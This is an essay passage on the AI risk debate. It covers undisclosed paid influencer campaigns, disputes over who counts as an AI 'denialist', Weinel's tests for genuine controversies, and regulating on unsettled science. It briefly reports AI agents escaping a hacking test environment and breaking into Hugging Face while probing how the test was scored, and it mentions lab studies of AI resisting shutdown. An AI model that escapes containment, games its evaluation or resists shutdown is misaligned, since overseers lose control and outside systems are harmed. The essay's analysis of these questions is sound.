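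Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* describes a larger operation, in which more than 80 influencers probably took money to promote articles about AI, in at least two dozen campaigns that ran until November 2026. Most did not disclose the payments. Some of the articles attacked "AI doomers", and only three urged caution about AI. The reporter, Philip Dowdell, noticed that many posts on X used links that passed through the same tracking address, which he traced to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays influencers for each click or sign-up.

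One post was labeled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. This is good evidence that the group used the network, but it does not show that the group paid for the other campaigns. Many of them promoted sales of Nvidia's chips to China or attacked OpenAI and Anthropic for being "woke", which it would be odd for friends of OpenAI's president to fund. Urban Legend has many clients, some with conflicting aims, and declined to comment. Model Republic is connected to the Midas Project, a watchdog critical of the AI industry, but it published its data so that others could check them.

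Supporters of regulation also pay for persuasion. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports on a campaign to win Republicans over to AI safeguards. Public First Action announced the campaign openly, which makes it easier to judge than a post whose author hides the payment.

Paid posts, even accurate ones, mislead readers about how many people hold an opinion independently. Someone who sees eighty accounts recommend the same article may think that eighty people found it convincing, when one client paid for all the posts. Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project have also reported links between Build American AI and two accounts that seem to be on opposite sides, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". If they are right, a reader cannot assume that even an extreme opponent of the industry really opposes it. This is a serious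 difficulty for anyone who counts a comment thread as an extended peer community. A council can make its twelve panel members declare who pays them, but it cannot make strangers on X do so.

### Who counts as a denialist

People used the word "denialist" in this dispute well before the influencers joined it. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sorted more than thirty objections to worrying about AI into six groups. Some concern priorities, such as the claim that superintelligence is centuries away. Others are technical, such as the claim that an AI cannot hurt anyone because it has no body. Yampolskiy also collected the names that sceptics had called people like him, including "fearmongers", "luddite" and "AI weenies".

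He defined AI risk denial as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus, a definition he took from writing about climate change. He wrote that denying any risk from existing systems is "pure denialism". He sensibly distinguished this from doubt about future superintelligent systems, which he considered only scepticism because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that does not exist.

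Yampolskiy is less careful elsewhere in the paper. He accuses sceptics of rejecting the AI safety community's scientific consensus on superintelligence, but agreement among people who chose to work on a danger is weak evidence that it is real. He also cites open letters signed by thousands of AI practitioners, yet he dismisses many sceptical AI researchers as the wrong experts, on the grounds that someone who knows all about cement need not know where to put the emergency exits. Collins and Evans would agree that knowing how to build something does not make someone an expert in its safety. But most of the practitioners who signed the letters were also experts in building AI rather than in its safety, so he cannot consistently cite their worries as evidence while dismissing the sceptics for lacking the right expertise.

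More recently, people have applied the label to doubts about what AI can do. Louis Rosenberg, who runs the company Unanimous AI, published an essay titled "The rise of AI denialism". According to Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, a reply by the lawyer Richard Stevens, Rosenberg meant people who call chatbot output "slop" or say that progress has hit a wall. Rosenberg explained their attitude as the first stage of grief, because humans fear losing their place as the cleverest beings on Earth.

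Stevens objects that the essay names no actual denialist and that it shifts from denialism, the rejection of well-established facts, to denial, a common reaction to bad news. Calling critics grief-stricken lets a writer avoid answering them. Stevens would accept the label "denialist" for someone who said that AI systems never improve. He is a fellow at a centre of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, and biologists often accuse supporters of intelligent design of denying evolution. He therefore has his own reasons to dislike the word, but his complaint is fair.

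Those who said AI progress had hit a wall were wrong, as AI has continued to improve rapidly. But a mistaken forecast is not denial, and some of the doubters had evidence. In 2025 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized trial in which AI tools seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, the design failed because programmers dropped out or changed their tasks to avoid working without AI. Doubters who cited the first trial in the summer of 2025 were following the evidence, but if they still cite it to describe current tools, they are ignoring what happened next. Because AI changes so fast, people can drift from scepticism towards denial by repeating the same claim.

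### Testing the claims one at a time

People are hard to classify as denialists or alarmists because most hold a mixture of views. Weinel's tests for counterfeit controversies work better on single claims. The tests concern fit with existing science, expertise, supporting research and ongoing argument among experts.

| Claim | What there is to go on | What someone who rejects it is doing |
|---|---|---|
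| AI agents have broken out of test environments | Investigations of actual incidents | Denying a finding, unless they can fault the investigations |
| Some AI systems treat groups of people unequally | Measurements of particular systems | Denying a finding, though they may reasonably doubt it of a given system |
| People will always be able to switch off an AI that misbehaves | Laboratory tests that raise doubts, and divided experts | Taking a side in a live argument |
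| AI will probably cause human extinction | Arguments and forecasts | Doubting a forecast |
| AI will certainly not cause human extinction | Arguments and forecasts | Doubting a forecast |
| Talk of extinction is an industry strategy | Timing and incentives | Disputing a piece of recent history |

The first claim is the best documented. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR investigated and published its account in August, and OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot". Suppose an influencer now posts that the break-in never happened. He probably has no relevant expertise and has done no research, and experts are not arguing about whether it happened. By Weinel's rule, a government could ignore the resulting fuss.

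Specialists can accept the facts of the break-in and still genuinely disagree about what it means. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. One specialist may regard this as an early sign that capable AI will evade control, and another as the predictable result of a badly secured test.

The claim that AI might cause human extinction passes the same tests, though less easily. Those who make it try to build on what computer scientists know, and some of them are among the most accomplished researchers in the field. Experts are plainly still arguing about it. The research test is the hardest to pass, because nobody can run an experiment on extinction. But Weinel counts theoretical work as research, and laboratory studies bear on some of the steps that a catastrophe would require, such as an AI's resistance to being switched off. Critics could say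 that without a direct experiment the warning is no better than the one about kiwi fruit, but a test that demanded direct observation would exclude every warning about something that has never happened.

The AI risk dispute passes the tests, but Weinel says that this shows only that a controversy is genuine, not whom a layperson should believe. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely is therefore not a denialist, since there is no well-supported finding for him to deny. People who think extinction likely are not denying a well-supported finding either. Parents who still blamed the MMR vaccine after the large Danish study were rejecting good evidence that it was safe, but there is no comparable study of advanced AI. "Alarmist" is a fair description of someone who says that science has shown we are all going to die, but not of someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent and gives her reasons.

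The verdict also depends on when someone applies the tests. Yampolskiy quotes a panel that the main American association for AI research convened in 2009. Its members reviewed the idea that computers might design ever more intelligent computers, and were sceptical of it and of any large-scale loss of control. An official who applied the last test in 2010 might well have concluded that the experts had considered the danger and rejected it. Weinel allows a question to reopen when there are new discoveries, and this one has reopened. But the official would have recorded the dispute as "counterfeit", and such records are slow to change. It would be wise to give any such verdict about AI an expiry date.

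Weinel's tests do not suit the last claim in the table, because it is about what some executives intended. Historians and courts settle such questions with letters, memos and witnesses. The documents that Merrell Williams copied settled the question for tobacco, and Kayser-Bril's theory may remain unsettled until somebody provides similar evidence.

### Whether to wait for settled science

If the chance of extinction from AI is not a scientific finding, governments have to decide whether they may act on it anyway. Some people who are very worried about AI still want to keep the ordinary rule that policy should rest on established science. They compare science to a court, which refuses to hear rumours about the defendant even though rumours are sometimes true. This lets some guilty people go free, but a court that listened to rumours would probably do worse. They fear that governments allowed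 to act on speculative arguments would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write careful rules for AI. The upheaval in the American vaccine committee makes this fear concrete, because officials who distrust vaccines already hold power and would welcome a lower standard of proof.

Some of the same people accept the reply that the ordinary rule may be fatal if the danger arrives before the proof. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, roughly eighty years before scientists reached a rough consensus. Climate change was slow enough to leave time for action even after that delay, but AI may not be. METR's trouble with its programmers shows how quickly a careful study can go out of date.

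Arrhenius is a slightly misleading example, because people remember him for being right. Plenty of other scientists must have published alarming calculations in the 1890s that turned out to be wrong, and a government that had acted on all of them would have wasted a lot of money. Still, the reply is correct that waiting is also a decision and can be the more dangerous one.

A cost-benefit calculation does not resolve the disagreement by itself. Suppose a safety rule for AI would cost $1 billion and remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 trillion. The expected benefit is $10 billion, so the rule looks cheap. But an anti-vaccine campaigner can do the same calculation with a probability he made up. Funtowicz and Ravetz's idea of a pedigree, which concerns where a number came from, helps here. The campaigner's number conflicts with studies of hundreds of thousands of children. The number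 for AI has a poor pedigree because it comes from experts who disagree widely, but no good study contradicts it.

A government could therefore relax the ordinary rule without abandoning it. It would follow good studies where they exist, but where none exist yet and delay is risky, it could act on the best available arguments, preferably with reversible measures. This policy would give opponents of vaccines very little help if officials applied it honestly. A dishonest minister could announce that the vaccine studies are worthless and the question is open, but that would be a claim that scientists are divided, and Weinel's tests are meant for checking such claims.

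Hiscott proposes the right kind of measures. She would have developers register their models, document risky behaviour and monitor what happens after release, and she would fund research institutes independent of the industry. She calls these process rules and compares them to nutrition labels, which tell people what is in their food without banning any of it. Such rules cost less, so they need less evidence to justify them, and they produce evidence that could justify stricter rules later.

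However, she is too confident that process rules cannot lead to a ban. If a health minister ordered every existing vaccine to pass a new trial before doctors gave another dose, that would be a process rule in form, but children would go without the vaccine until the trial was over. The effect of a process rule depends on whether the product can be used while its maker gathers the evidence. A company that only has to report its test results can keep selling its model, but one that has to prove the model safe cannot start selling it until it has done so. People who expect a catastrophe will want the second kind of rule, since a report would be little use if the model did its damage on the first day. Their case will be much stronger if they can cite something the particular model did in a test than if they can cite only a general probability of extinction.
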